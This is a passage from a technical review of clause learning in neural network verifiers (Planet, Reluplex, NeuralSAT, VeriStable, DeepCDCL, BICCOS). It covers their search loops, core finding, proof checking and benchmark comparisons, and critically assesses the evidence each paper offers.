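Neither version guarantees a minimal core, because a phase fixed early may stay in the clause even if it belongs to a different contradiction from the one that ends the loop. Chinneck addresses this by testing the remaining phases one at a time afterwards, a step Ehlers does not describe.

General-purpose solvers such as Yices find a core with less work by using the simplex computation that has just failed. Ehlers thought this method less suitable for networks because the relaxation adds so many constraints unrelated to the chosen phases. His only evidence was that Yices did poorly in his experiments, but that could have other causes.

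Planet's clauses hold throughout the search tree because the triangles never change. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) contrasts Planet, which builds a single approximation of the network, with its own verifiers, which rebuild the approximation for every subproblem. If some phases contradict Planet's triangles, the contradiction therefore cannot depend on a bound that was tightened in one branch. This makes learning simple, but the triangles stay as wide in every branch as they were at the root.

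### The experiments

Ehlers ran Planet on a laptop in 2017, and the networks were tiny even then. The results are of historical interest.

One network predicted whether two vehicles on curved paths would collide. It had six inputs, 40 linear nodes, a max-pooling layer, 19 ReLUs and two output ReLUs. For 100 inputs, Ehlers searched for the largest change that could not alter the prediction, which produced 500 queries, each with a one-hour time limit. He compared Planet with Yices and with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser.

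Yices and Gurobi both took too long to be practical when given only the plain encoding of the network. Ehlers then added the constraints from Planet's relaxation. Yices improved but was still slower than Planet, while Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet on most queries. The comparison was not quite even because Gurobi is highly optimised, Planet relied on the slower open-source solver GLPK, and Yices calculates with exact fractions. Planet uses ordinary floating-point numbers with a safety margin of 0.0001, and its answers agreed with those of Yices.

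The other network recognised handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with an accuracy of 95.05%. It had 784 input pixels, 507 convolutional nodes, 48 max-pooling nodes with 16 inputs each, and only 18 ReLUs. Ehlers had to simplify it from an existing design because computing a single bound in the original network took more than 30 minutes.

| Query on the digit network | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|
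| An image whose score for "2" leads every other score by 20 | SAT | 4 min 25 s |
| The same with a lead of 30 | SAT | 32 min 35 s |
| The same with a lead of 35 | none | stopped after 4 h |
| The same with a lead of 50 | UNSAT | 4 min 41 s |
| A certain "3" read as a "4", inner pixels changed by up to 8% | UNSAT | 1 min 47 s |
| The same with changes of up to 12% | none | stopped after 4 h |
| The same "3" read as a "4", with noise that differs by at most 5% between neighbouring pixels | UNSAT | 9 min 2 s |

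The times rise steeply near the point where the answer switches from SAT to UNSAT. On the query with a lead of 35, Gurobi found no answer within four hours either, even with the constraints from the relaxation.

Ehlers never ran Planet without clause learning, so these experiments don't isolate its effect. He reports that elastic filtering made the clauses "much shorter", but gives no clause lengths, and no running times for a version with naive clauses. Gurobi was slightly faster than Planet using the relaxation but none of Planet's learned clauses, which suggests that the relaxation mattered more. On the query with changes of up to 12%, Ehlers noticed that Planet was learning long clauses. Long clauses exclude very little, so learning seems to have helped least on this query, where it was badly needed.

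### Reluplex and contradictory bounds

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in the same year, made more limited use of failed branches. It extends the simplex method so that a ReLU's input and output may temporarily violate the ReLU function, and it splits a neuron only after five attempts to repair the violation. It derives tighter variable bounds as it runs. If a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the current branch is UNSAT. Katz and colleagues give an example with eight nested splits in which the contradiction follows from split 5 but is detected only after split 8. Reluplex can then undo splits 8, 7 and 6 together, without trying their other phases. They implemented this technique, which is called backjumping.

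The Reluplex paper does not describe any learned clauses, however, and lists "advanced conflict analysis techniques" as future work. Bunel and colleagues write that both Planet and Reluplex use conflict analysis to find impossible combinations of splits, but Reluplex does so only in a narrower sense. It can determine that splits 1 to 5 are enough for a contradiction, which yields only the naive clause over those five, but it does not look for a smaller core. On the query about a distant, slow aircraft, Reluplex needed 1,522,384 splits and about 110 hours to prove the property for 41 networks, and it timed out on the other four.

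### The cost of the extra linear programs

Planet's additional linear programs may take more time than the clauses save. Ehlers reports that Planet spends most of its time on linear programming, but this doesn't establish that the additional programs are too slow, because the time also includes the initial bounds and the ordinary checks in step 3. More direct evidence comes from *DeepCDCL* (2024), a later verifier that also uses elastic filtering. The filtering often took a significant amount of time, and DeepCDCL moved it to a separate thread.

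Chinneck's experience with linear models was more encouraging. He writes that finding a core usually takes a small fraction of the time needed to discover the contradiction, because each linear program differs little from the one before and the solver can start from the previous solution. But he was comparing the filter with solving a large model from scratch. In a branch-and-bound search, the ordinary check can also start from the solution of a similar subproblem, so the extra linear programs are likely to take longer relative to that check.

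Bunel and colleagues measured the average time several verifiers took per subproblem on the aircraft collision avoidance networks. Planet took 0.0015 seconds, Reluplex 0.30 seconds, and their own verifier, reluBaB, 1.69 seconds. Like Planet, reluBaB splits neurons and uses triangles, but it recomputes all bounds for every subproblem and learns no clauses. It did significantly better than Planet overall on these networks, even though it took about a thousand times longer per subproblem. On Ehlers's much smaller vehicle network, it was far slower than Planet.

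These figures make it unlikely that elastic filtering was Planet's main problem on the aircraft networks, where Planet solved each subproblem quickly but had far too many of them. Bunel and colleagues attribute the difference to the recomputed bounds. Planet could not simply have adopted these bounds, because its clauses rely on the fixed triangles. The comparison is of little use for judging the value of the clauses, because the two programs also differed in search order, programming language and linear programming solver.

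The objection is strongest for long clauses, which require the most linear programs and exclude the fewest activation patterns. A verifier could limit the number of linear programs by stopping the filter after a few rounds and using the naive clause instead.

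## NeuralSAT, which combines clause learning with bound propagation

Planet's bounds were loose because it kept its triangle relaxations fixed so that its short clauses would hold throughout the search. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) introduced NeuralSAT, a verifier that learns clauses but also recomputes the bounds in every subproblem, mostly by bound propagation. The paper doesn't describe a method for finding an infeasible core, so most of the learned clauses are probably naive.

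### The search loop

NeuralSAT follows the DPLL(T) scheme, with one Boolean variable per hidden neuron. Its initial clauses all have the form r ∨ ¬r, which is always true. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Unit propagation applies the learned clauses and records the reason for every forced phase in an implication graph.
2. A linear programming solver checks whether the phases chosen so far are compatible with the input region and the undesired outputs. This linear program ignores the ReLUs of undecided neurons.
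3. If it has a solution and every neuron has a phase, the answer is SAT. Otherwise the solver tightens the bounds on the inputs, and bound propagation starts from this smaller box to compute new bounds for all neurons and outputs.
4. If the new bounds exclude the undesired outputs, the subproblem is UNSAT. If not, every neuron whose bounds now allow only one phase gets that phase.
5. NeuralSAT picks an undecided neuron, gives it a random phase and returns to step 1.

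NeuralSAT picks the neuron in step 5 by quickly estimating the output bounds that each possible split would give. If step 1, 2 or 4 produces a contradiction, NeuralSAT learns a clause and backtracks. If the contradiction occurs before any decision, the answer is UNSAT.

Tightening the inputs in step 3 lets bound propagation use phase constraints, which it otherwise could not. In the small one-input network, making the second neuron active shrinks the input interval from [−4, 4] to [2, 4], and propagation then shows that the first neuron must be active too. The effect is probably much weaker on images, where a single phase constraint involves hundreds of pixels and hardly narrows the range of any one of them.

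### From a refuted subproblem to a clause

The paper's first example has inputs −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −2 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2, and two hidden neurons with z₁ = −0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 and z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1. The output is y = −h₁ + h₂ − 1, and the undesired outputs are y > 0. The first bound is y ≤ 1, so NeuralSAT has to split and makes the second neuron inactive. Then h₂ = 0 and y ≤ −1, which refutes the subproblem. The trail has only one phase, so the learned clause is r₂.

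After backtracking, unit propagation makes the second neuron active. This means x₁ + x₂ must be at least 1, which requires x₂ ≥ 0 and therefore z₁ ≥ 0.5, so step 4 makes the first neuron active as well. With both neurons active, y = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3, which is at most −0.5. The contradiction involves r₁ and r₂, but r₁ followed from r₂, so NeuralSAT traces the conflict to r₂ alone. No decision led to r₂, so NeuralSAT returns UNSAT.

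Unit propagation can also run into a conflict without any arithmetic. Another example in the paper has four clauses:

- C1: ¬r₁ ∨ r₂
- C2: ¬r₁ ∨ r₃ ∨ r₅
- C3: ¬r₂ ∨ r₄
- C4: ¬r₃ ∨ ¬r₄

The fifth neuron has been inactive since decision level 3, and at level 6 NeuralSAT makes the first neuron active. C1 then forces r₂, C3 forces r₄ and C2 forces r₃, which violates C4. NeuralSAT starts from C4 and removes the forced phases by *resolution*. Resolution takes two clauses, one containing a literal and the other its opposite, and infers the "or" of all their other literals. Resolving C4 with C2 gives ¬r₄ ∨ ¬r₁ ∨ r₅. Resolving this with C3 and then C1 leaves ¬r₁ ∨ r₅. This clause involves only decisions from levels 3 and 6, so the search returns to level 3, where the clause immediately makes the first neuron inactive.

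Resolution needs a violated clause to start from, and a bound that refutes a subproblem does not supply one. The paper gives no explicit rule for this case. In the first example, NeuralSAT takes all current phases and removes those that followed from others. If it always does this, it learns the naive clause. Suppose it decided p and q, p forced s, and the bound refutes all three together. The starting clause is ¬p ∨ ¬q ∨ ¬s. Resolving away s leaves ¬p ∨ ¬q, which keeps both decisions even if p alone was enough for the contradiction. On leaf 1 of the three-neuron example, NeuralSAT would learn "*c* inactive or *a* active", whereas Planet's filter finds "*a* active".

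Duong and colleagues cite Chinneck and Dravnieks, whose elastic filter Planet uses, but only in a list of techniques that help SAT solvers. The PICID paper describes earlier verifiers of this type as either using naive clauses or solving again to shorten them. As far as the NeuralSAT paper shows, NeuralSAT does use naive clauses for contradictions found by linear programming or bound propagation. The description doesn't fit conflicts in unit propagation, where NeuralSAT can get a shorter clause by resolution without solving again.

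An advantage of naive clauses is that they contain every decision on the trail, so NeuralSAT can recompute its bounds in every branch without recording where each bound came from.

### Do the restarts work because of the clauses?

If the clauses from refuted bounds are all naive, NeuralSAT without restarts is ordinary branch and bound, because each clause only forces the opposite of the latest decision, which a backtracking search would try next anyway.

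After a restart, NeuralSAT splits the neurons in a different order, so a clause learned earlier may force a neuron's phase near the root of the new search tree. Clauses learned in different trees may also contradict each other during unit propagation, which can produce shorter clauses.

Duong and colleagues tested restarts on CIFAR_GDVB, a set of 60 hard UNSAT queries about image classifiers, with 30 minutes per query. They allowed three restarts, each after 300 branches or 50 seconds. NeuralSAT solved 58 queries with restarts and 38 without. The median number of decisions was 9% lower with restarts.

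This result is expected if the clauses became useful only after a restart, but it is weak evidence that they caused the improvement, because the experiment did not include a version that restarts and discards its clauses. Duong and colleagues argue that such a version would amount to rerunning the verifier with another random seed and would help little, but they give no measurements. A new split order can make a large difference by itself. In the three-neuron example, splitting *a* first and then *b* gives three leaves instead of six, without any learned clauses.

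The clause lengths don't settle the matter either. On the largest network, with 62,464 neurons, the average clause had 16 literals. Duong and colleagues stress that such a clause blocks 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ assignments, but this is only one in 65,536 of all assignments. A thousand clauses of exactly this length would exclude at most 1.5% of them.

### Comparison with other verifiers

The main comparison used four existing benchmarks and CIFAR_GDVB. The strongest baseline was α,β-CROWN, which won the 2022 verification competition. It builds on Wang and colleagues' bound propagation and learns no clauses. MN-BaB, another branch-and-bound verifier, also learns no clauses. The table gives the number of UNSAT queries each verifier solved.

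| Benchmark | UNSAT queries | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | MN-BaB | Marabou (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 139 | 139 | 137 | 105 | 138 |
| MNISTFC (digits) | 56 | 56 | 34 | 36 | 35 |
| CIFAR2020 (images) | 149 | 148 | 144 | 145 | – |
| RESNET_A/B (images) | 49 | 49 | 38 | 34 | – |
| CIFAR_GDVB (images) | 60 | 60 | 58 | 47 | – |
| Total | 453 | 452 | 411 | 367 | 173 |

NeuralSAT also found all 136 known counterexamples, three more than α,β-CROWN. This has little to do with clause learning, because NeuralSAT runs two adversarial attacks before the search, and many of the counterexamples may come from those attacks. On small problems such as the collision avoidance networks, it also splits the input region instead of relying only on neuron phases.

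Duong and colleagues compare NeuralSAT with Marabou to judge the benefit of clause learning, since both follow the DPLL(T) scheme and Marabou learns no clauses. But Marabou did slightly better on the two benchmarks with small networks and could not run on the others. Even if it had run on them all, the two programs differ in so many other ways that comparing them would reveal little about the effect of clause learning. The α,β-CROWN result is more informative, since that program solved all 60 hard queries without learning any clauses. However, its developers had tuned it for years, while NeuralSAT was a prototype that used the same settings for every benchmark.

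### Parallel search and stable neurons

The first version of NeuralSAT processed one partial assignment at a time, because CDCL uses each conflict to determine where the search goes next. This leaves much of a graphics processor idle, since the processor could compute bounds for thousands of subproblems at once. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced VeriStable, an extension that changes this search loop.

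VeriStable keeps a list of partial assignments, each with its own implication graph. In every round it takes up to n of them, 4,000 in the experiments, and runs unit propagation and the bound computations on all of them in parallel. A refuted assignment yields a clause. VeriStable splits every other assignment into two that give one more neuron opposite phases. It collects the clauses when the round ends and uses them in the next. It does not backtrack, because the opposite of every decision is already on the list.

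This arrangement makes the clauses even less important within a single tree. In the paper's example, VeriStable splits a neuron, refutes the inactive case and learns that the neuron must be active. The neuron is already active in the only other subproblem on the list, so the clause has no effect unless the search restarts.

The other addition, *neuron stabilisation*, fixes neurons' phases by tightening their bounds instead of by using clauses. VeriStable selects up to 64 undecided neurons whose lower or upper bound is closest to zero. It then uses the optimiser Gurobi to compute tighter bounds for each one, using a mixed-integer program that contains the network, the property and the phases chosen so far. If the new bounds lie on one side of zero, the neuron is stable and needs no split below that point in the tree. In the example, one neuron's input initially lies between −0.16 and 0.9.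 Gurobi raises the lower bound to 0, so the neuron must be active.

These programs can take a substantial share of the running time. They fix few neurons on average, mostly early in the search, when each fixed neuron removes the largest part of the tree.

The 2024 paper measures these changes on MNIST_GDVB, a set of 90 digit-recognition queries. Of these, 51 could be solved by at least one verifier, and all 51 were UNSAT. The averages below count an unsolved query as 900 seconds, the time limit.

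| Version | Solved, out of 51 | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 |
| With stabilisation | 6 | 833 |
| With parallel search | 14 | 713 |
| Parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 |
| Parallel search and stabilisation | 38 | 431 |
| All three | 48 | 330 |

Stabilisation adds little to a sequential search but lets a parallel one solve 24 more queries. Duong and colleagues explain that it makes the tree narrower, so the same number of parallel computations covers more of each level. Restarts add three solved queries without stabilisation and ten with it. If the clauses are naive and only matter after a restart, clause learning can have contributed at most these small gains to the parallel versions. Some of the gain may again come from the new split order. As in the earlier paper, no version has clause learning switched off.

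VeriStable solved 440 UNSAT queries across five benchmarks, against 432 for α,β-CROWN, and is presented as the new state of the art. The whole difference comes from MNIST_GDVB, where VeriStable solved 48 and α,β-CROWN 40; each solved 392 in total on the other four benchmarks. MNIST_GDVB was made hard by removing every query that α,β-CROWN or MN-BaB could solve within 200 seconds. No queries were removed for being easy for VeriStable, so the selection favours it. α,β-CROWN was also run with settings borrowed from another digit benchmark, because its default settings did poorly.

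### Proofs that a second program can check

A bug in any of these verifiers can produce a wrong UNSAT answer, which is harder to notice than a wrong SAT answer because there is no counterexample to test. In their 2023 paper, Duong and colleagues expected to obtain proofs from NeuralSAT's implication graphs and resolution steps. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) instead proposes a format that records only the search tree, so verifiers without clause learning can produce such proofs too.

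An *activation pattern tree proof* (APTP) declares the network's variables, the input region and the undesired outputs, and lists the neuron phases at every refuted leaf. If a search splits neuron 4 and then, in the active case, neuron 2, the list has three entries: "4 inactive", "4 active and 2 inactive" and "4 active and 2 active". The weights stay in the network file. The format has no field for learned clauses, so if a clause allowed the verifier to skip a branch, the proof must still list that branch as a leaf.

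The checker first confirms that the tree contains both phases of every split neuron. It then builds a mixed-integer program for each leaf from the network, the property and the leaf's phases, with a 0-or-1 variable for each neuron that may still have either phase. Gurobi must show that each program has no solution. If it finds a solution for any leaf, the checker rejects the proof.

The proof therefore lists the cases to check but contains no evidence that any of them is impossible. The certificates that Isac and colleagues added to Marabou do contain such evidence, as multipliers, so their checker only has to traverse a tree and compute linear combinations, without division. The APTP checker has to refute every leaf from scratch. In principle, even a proof with a single leaf and no phases would be correct for any UNSAT query, but Gurobi would then have to solve the whole query. The APTP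 checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for NeuralSAT, but this count excludes Gurobi, which also has to be correct.

To reduce the work, the checker stabilises neurons before it begins, processes leaves in parallel, and can test a parent node before its children. If the parent is UNSAT, both children are too, so the last split was unnecessary. The same test could shorten NeuralSAT's learned clauses by dropping the most recent decision, though each test would require another solver call.

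*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* reports experiments on 400 UNSAT robustness queries over 16 networks with 64 to 3,920 neurons. Verification, proof generation and checking together had to finish within 1,000 seconds. NeuralSAT with the new checker met this limit for 363 queries, while Marabou with its own checker met it for 70. Much of this gap may come from Marabou's slower search rather than its checker.

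The paper's conference slides contain a better comparison of the checkers, on 54 queries that Marabou had verified, with its proofs converted to APTP. The median checking time was 3 seconds for the APTP checker and 4 for Marabou's, but the mean was 9 seconds against 204, and the slowest proof took 38 seconds against 785. (The slides swap the labels "mean" and "median", which can't be right for these numbers.) Surprisingly, solving the leaves again was faster than checking multipliers, possibly because the APTP checker uses a highly optimised solver and can skip whole groups of leaves.

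The checker also works on proofs from α,β-CROWN. It certified between 93.7% and 99.4% of the proofs from each of four configurations, two of α,β-CROWN and two of NeuralSAT. In their best configurations, NeuralSAT's proofs averaged 95 leaves with 601 unstable neurons per leaf, while α,β-CROWN's averaged 230 leaves with 414 unstable neurons per leaf. Gurobi therefore has to do more of the case analysis for NeuralSAT's proofs. The checker could not certify some queries with small trees because the mixed-integer programs at the leaves were too hard to solve in time.

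## DeepCDCL, which learns clauses in separate threads

Planet pauses its search while elastic filtering shortens a clause. *DeepCDCL* (Liu, Yang, Zhang and Huang, 2024) keeps the filter but runs it in parallel with the search. Some threads refute subproblems, while others work out which phases each refutation needed. This avoids the pause, but the short clauses arrive late, and the threads that produce them can't search.

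### Solvers, analysers and two pools

Each *solver thread* combines two existing programs. Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, handles the clauses, and Marabou handles the arithmetic. Each *analyser thread* takes a refuted trail and uses Gurobi to look for a core. The threads exchange their results through two pools, one for refuted trails and one for learned clauses. A solver thread repeats the following steps:

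1. It fetches new clauses from the pool and applies unit propagation.
2. If this violates a clause, it traces the conflict, backtracks and returns to step 1.
3. Otherwise it computes bounds for the subproblem, and solves a linear program if the bounds settle nothing.
4. If the subproblem is UNSAT, it puts the trail into the pool, backtracks and returns to step 1. If there is no decision left to undo, the answer to the query is UNSAT.
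5. If the subproblem remains open, it searches locally for a real counterexample. If it finds one, the answer is SAT. Otherwise it splits another neuron.

In step 4 the solver continues before any analyser has looked at the trail. Suppose the trail has thirty decisions, and decisions 3 and 17 are enough to cause the contradiction. An ordinary CDCL solver that knew this would jump back to level 3 at once, but a DeepCDCL solver can at first only undo decision 30. If decisions 3 and 17 are still on its trail when the short clause excluding that pair reaches the pool, unit propagation finds the clause violated, and the solver then jumps back to level 3.

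All solvers work on the same query, so a clause from one can prune the search of another. The clauses are meant only for that query. *MUC-G4* (2025), which verifies compressed versions of a network, notes that DeepCDCL does not extend its method to that setting.

### Three sources of clauses

The first source is the naive clause, which has to be the negation of the conjunction of the path. Liu and colleagues describe it as the negation of the disjunction, but for the trail "*c* active, *a* inactive", that would rule out each phase separately, not just the combination.

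That mistake could produce a wrong answer. In the three-neuron network, suppose outputs of 2.05 or more are undesired. The input (1, 1) is then a counterexample, with an output of 2.1 and *c* active. The trail "*c* active, *a* inactive" is still UNSAT, but the wrong negation would force *c* to be inactive everywhere. The output could then reach only 2.0, so the verifier would miss this counterexample and report UNSAT. The deductions in the paper's case study follow the correct rule, so the mistake is probably in the text and not in the program.

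The second source is bound propagation after each split. If the new bounds show that a neuron can have only one phase, DeepCDCL records this as a clause. The clause must normally include the decisions that led to the new bounds. In the one-input network, shortening r₁ ∨ ¬r₂ to r₁ would wrongly force the first neuron to be active even when the solver has made the second neuron inactive.

Elastic filtering is the third source, and the only one of the three that sets out to find a smaller core.

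DeepCDCL also divides the input region into parts a limited number of times, which helps most when the network has few inputs. This makes sharing clauses riskier, because a clause that depends on one part may be false on another. For example, the first neuron of the one-input network is always active for x between 2 and 4 but inactive at x = −1. The paper does not explain how DeepCDCL stops a solver from using clauses that depend on a different part.

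### Binary search for a core

The filter starts from the initial constraints, as in Planet, but DeepCDCL's solvers use tighter bounds and can refute some trails that the filter cannot.

Suppose outputs of 2.9 or more are undesired for the three-neuron network. Once *c* is active, recomputed triangles limit the output to about 2.77, which refutes the subproblem. The root triangles still allow 3.1 even with *c* fixed as active, so the filter finds no contradiction and only the naive clause remains.

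Liu and colleagues found that elastic filtering wasted too much time on trails of this kind. They therefore impose all the phases at the start. If the linear program still has a solution, the analyser can abandon the trail after one solver call. (An elastic filter could also detect this in its first round, since the smallest sum of slacks would be zero.)

If all the phases together give a contradiction, DeepCDCL uses binary search to find a conflict clause. The paper gives no pseudocode, but the standard method works because adding a phase can never restore a solution. If we add thirty phases in a fixed order, one of them is the first to produce a contradiction, and binary search finds it by solving at most five more linear programs.

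Suppose again that phases 3 and 17 form the only core. The contradiction then first appears at phase 17. The analyser could stop here, after six linear programs, with a clause of 17 literals, 15 of them unnecessary. It could instead keep phase 17 and search the first 16 phases in the same way, which finds phase 3. A last search confirms that these two phases are enough. This gives a minimal core after at most 13 linear programs in total, whereas removing the phases one at a time takes 30.

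Elastic filtering could find the same core with only three linear programs if the largest slacks fell on the right phases. Binary search depends less on luck, but it has to be repeated for every member of the core, which takes a lot of computation if the core is long. When nearly all thirty phases belong to the core, removing them one at a time takes less.

### Clauses that arrive too late

Solvers may refute trails faster than the analysers can process them. DeepCDCL gives each trail a timestamp and analyses only the latest one. This is sensible for depth-first search, because the newest trail shares most of its phases with the next subproblems. A short core in a skipped trail is lost unless it also appears in a later one, but the most useful cores are likely to reappear because they are the ones that occur in many trails.

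However, a clause prunes nothing if the solvers have already searched the region it excludes. In the six-leaf tree of the three-neuron network, the core "*a* inactive" from leaf 1 removes leaf 4 only if the analyser finds it before the solver reaches leaf 4. If finding a core takes as long as refuting thirty leaves, the search ends before the first short clause is available.

The same delay hardly matters in a large tree. If there were ten neurons like *c*, all split before *a* and *b*, the search could have 3,072 leaves. Suppose three analysers take the first three trails and find the cores "*a* inactive", "*b* inactive" and "*a* active, *b* active". All three resulting clauses are in the pool by about the 33rd refutation. The clauses cannot all hold, so the query is UNSAT, and the delay has added only about thirty refutations.

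Long clauses suffer more from delay than short ones, because a solver may finish the small regions they exclude within moments.

SAT solvers offer some evidence on how often this kind of work is wasted. *Concurrent Clause Strengthening* (2013) describes a solver whose second thread only shortens learned clauses, which it takes from a work set of up to 1,000. On average over 367 benchmarks, 34.6% of clauses dropped out of the work set, and the thread failed to shorten 30.2%. The second thread still made the solvers considerably faster, particularly on UNSAT formulas. The benefit is less clear for solvers that already search in parallel. *Learned Clause Minimization in Parallel SAT Solvers* (2019) reports that shortening clauses improved performance on only a fraction of the formulas. Shortening a clause for a network requires solving linear programs, so delays could well be longer.

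### The experiments

Liu and colleagues compared DeepCDCL with Marabou on two benchmarks. The first checked four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu aircraft collision avoidance networks. The second used seven digit-recognition networks trained on MNIST, ranging from 10 layers of 10 neurons to 6 layers of 256. For each MNIST query, the verifier had to determine whether changing the pixels of one of three images by up to 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1 could produce a particular wrong digit. They removed 97 of the 567 MNIST queries that an adversarial attack could solve.

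| | ACAS Xu | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 180 | 470 |
| Time limit per query | 30 min | 60 min |
| UNSAT queries solved, relative to Marabou | 47 more | 4 more |
| SAT queries solved, relative to Marabou | 2 more | 6 fewer |
| Largest speed-up | 205 times | 1,478 times |

(The paper does not label the figures in the ACAS Xu column, but they cannot include MNIST, where the largest speed-up was greater.)

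On ACAS Xu, 11 queries ran more than 100 times faster and 24 ran more than 10 times faster. On MNIST, DeepCDCL was faster on almost all UNSAT queries, and 75 queries ran at least 25% faster. The paper plots the individual running times but gives no averages.

DeepCDCL did less well on the SAT queries from MNIST. It solved three that Marabou could not, so Marabou must have solved nine that DeepCDCL could not. Liu and colleagues explain that Marabou's threads spread over a wider part of the search space, while a DeepCDCL solver that enters an UNSAT subtree stays there until it has refuted all of it. SAT solvers usually deal with this by restarting, but the paper does not mention restarts. Overall, DeepCDCL solved two fewer MNIST queries than Marabou.

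A case study shows how the clauses can shorten a search. The query concerns a network with two layers of 256 neurons and pixel changes of up to 0.05. Marabou explored 179 subproblems and refuted 90 paths, while DeepCDCL explored 17 and refuted 5. With rᵢ again meaning that neuron i is active, the learned clauses were:

- ¬r₁
- r₁ ∨ ¬r₂
- r₁ ∨ r₃

The first two clauses force neuron 2 to be inactive. The solver jumps back towards the root and adds this phase. Marabou then finds that neuron 3 must also be inactive. Because neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive, the third clause fails and the query is UNSAT.

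This example illustrates clause learning well, but it is a single query that the developers chose, and its perturbation size does not appear in the benchmark. Some of the difference may also come from splitting neurons in a different order.

### Clauses or threads?

Both programs ran with 20 threads, so extra threads cannot explain the gain. Marabou could use all 20 to search, whereas DeepCDCL searched with ten solvers and used the other ten threads for analysers, which shorten clauses. If anything, this split put DeepCDCL at a disadvantage.

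The gain may still have causes other than the clauses. DeepCDCL splits the input region, and Liu and colleagues also simplified the data structures that Marabou uses for backtracking. Input splitting could help a lot on ACAS Xu, whose networks have only five inputs, and very little on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. The results fit this explanation, since DeepCDCL solved 49 more queries than Marabou on ACAS Xu and two fewer on MNIST. But input splitting is unlikely to explain the faster UNSAT answers on MNIST, so the clauses probably contributed there.

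The largest speed-ups are hard to interpret. Marabou had at most an hour for each MNIST query, so DeepCDCL must have solved the one with the 1,478-fold speed-up in under 2.5 seconds, which is not enough time to solve many linear programs. The paper does not describe how the ten solvers divide the search, and if they try different split orders, one may have found a good order by chance.

The PICID paper, *Proof-Driven Clause Learning in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), gives a better-controlled comparison. It tested several versions of Marabou on a robot navigation benchmark, with a single processor for each query. On the 214 UNSAT queries, the average time was 8.29 seconds without clause learning, 3.18 with naive clauses and 3.09 with clauses from minimal cores that Gurobi computed. The learning versions also used restarts and a different rule for choosing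 splits, so the drop from 8.29 to 3.18 seconds cannot be attributed to the clauses alone.

The last two figures isolate the effect of shortening the clauses with Gurobi. The search had to wait for Gurobi in that experiment, and shortening the clauses saved only slightly more time than it took. Moving Gurobi to other threads, as DeepCDCL does, would remove most of the waiting. But each analyser still occupies a thread that could run another solver, and Liu and colleagues did not test DeepCDCL with twenty solvers and only naive clauses. They also did not test a version that waits for the filter, so they did not measure the benefit of running the filter in separate threads.

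## BICCOS, which turns failed branches into cutting planes

In DeepCDCL, the clause "neurons 1 and 3 are not both inactive" has no effect until one of the two neurons is fixed as active or inactive. In BICCOS ("branch-and-bound inferred cuts with constraint strengthening"), Zhou and colleagues write the same fact as a linear inequality and add it to the relaxation, where it can tighten the bounds of subproblems where neither neuron has been split. BICCOS is part of the verifier α,β-CROWN and computes its bounds by bound propagation, so it needs no linear programming solver.

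### Writing a refuted trail as an inequality

Let the *phase indicator* rᵢ be 1 if neuron i is active and 0 if it is inactive. (Zhou and colleagues write zᵢ, but z already stands for a neuron's input here.) Suppose the verifier has refuted a trail with p active and q inactive phases. To count how many of these phases another assignment shares, add up rᵢ for the neurons that are active on the trail and 1 − rᵢ for those that are inactive. The count reaches p + q only if the assignment agrees with the whole trail. No counterexample does, so its count is at most p + q − 1. Moving the constants to the right-hand side gives

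Σ rᵢ (over active phases) − Σ rᵢ (over inactive phases) ≤ p − 1.

If the trail makes neurons 1 and 3 inactive, then p = 0 and the inequality is −r₁ − r₃ ≤ −1, which is equivalent to r₁ + r₃ ≥ 1.

When every indicator is 0 or 1, the inequality is equivalent to the naive clause. A relaxation also allows values in between, and the inequality restricts those too. For example, if r₁ = r₃ = 0.4, the sum is only 0.8, so the cut excludes this point. The clause doesn't exclude it, because neither neuron has a phase yet and so neither literal is false.

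Excluding fractional indicators is useful because they limit the neurons' outputs. For a neuron whose input lies between l and u, the standard mixed-integer encoding consists of h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and two inequalities that contain the indicator:

- h ≤ u·r
- h ≤ z − l(1 − r)

Setting r = 1 forces h = z, and setting r = 0 forces h = 0. If r can be any number from 0 to 1, the four inequalities give exactly the triangle relaxation. On the upper edge of the triangle, r must equal h/u, so a cut on the indicators also rules out combinations of outputs.

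In the three-neuron network, the undesired outputs are y ≥ 2.2, and the relaxation at the root allows y up to 3.1. Suppose the verifier has refuted the trail "*a* active, *b* active", on which y is at most 2.1. The cut is r(a) + r(b) ≤ 1, where r(a) and r(b) are the two neurons' indicators. The inputs of both neurons are at most 2, so A ≤ 2r(a) and B ≤ 2r(b), and the cut gives A + B ≤ 2. Since C is at most 1, y is at most 2.1 over the whole input region. One refuted trail is therefore enough to prove the whole query UNSAT, whereas the clause "*a* inactive or *b* inactive" would have left the root bound at 3.1.

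Like a learned clause, the cut holds only for counterexamples and may exclude other inputs, such as x = (1, 0).

### How much stronger is a cut than a clause?

Zhou and colleagues' main argument against verifiers that keep their learned clauses in a SAT solver is that cuts also constrain fractional values. The argument is correct, but it depends on the cuts being short. A cut that forbids k neurons from all being active excludes a fractional point only if the k indicators average more than 1 − 1/k. This threshold is 0.5 for two neurons and about 0.97 for thirty. Relaxed solutions with thirty indicators averaging that close to 1 are probably rare, so a cut from a long trail does little more than the clause.

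A verifier with a SAT solver could also use each learned clause both in the SAT solver and as a cut in a linear program. Planet and DeepCDCL already solve linear programs to which they could add these cuts. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the conflicts such verifiers learn translate naturally into cuts, but they leave this combination to future work.

The BICCOS paper also objects that a SAT solver treats each ReLU as a Boolean variable, so it cannot fully use bound propagation to shorten the clauses it learns. This objection fits NeuralSAT, whose published description has no shortening step for refuted bounds. It applies less to Planet and DeepCDCL, which do shorten their clauses, though with linear programs rather than bound propagation.

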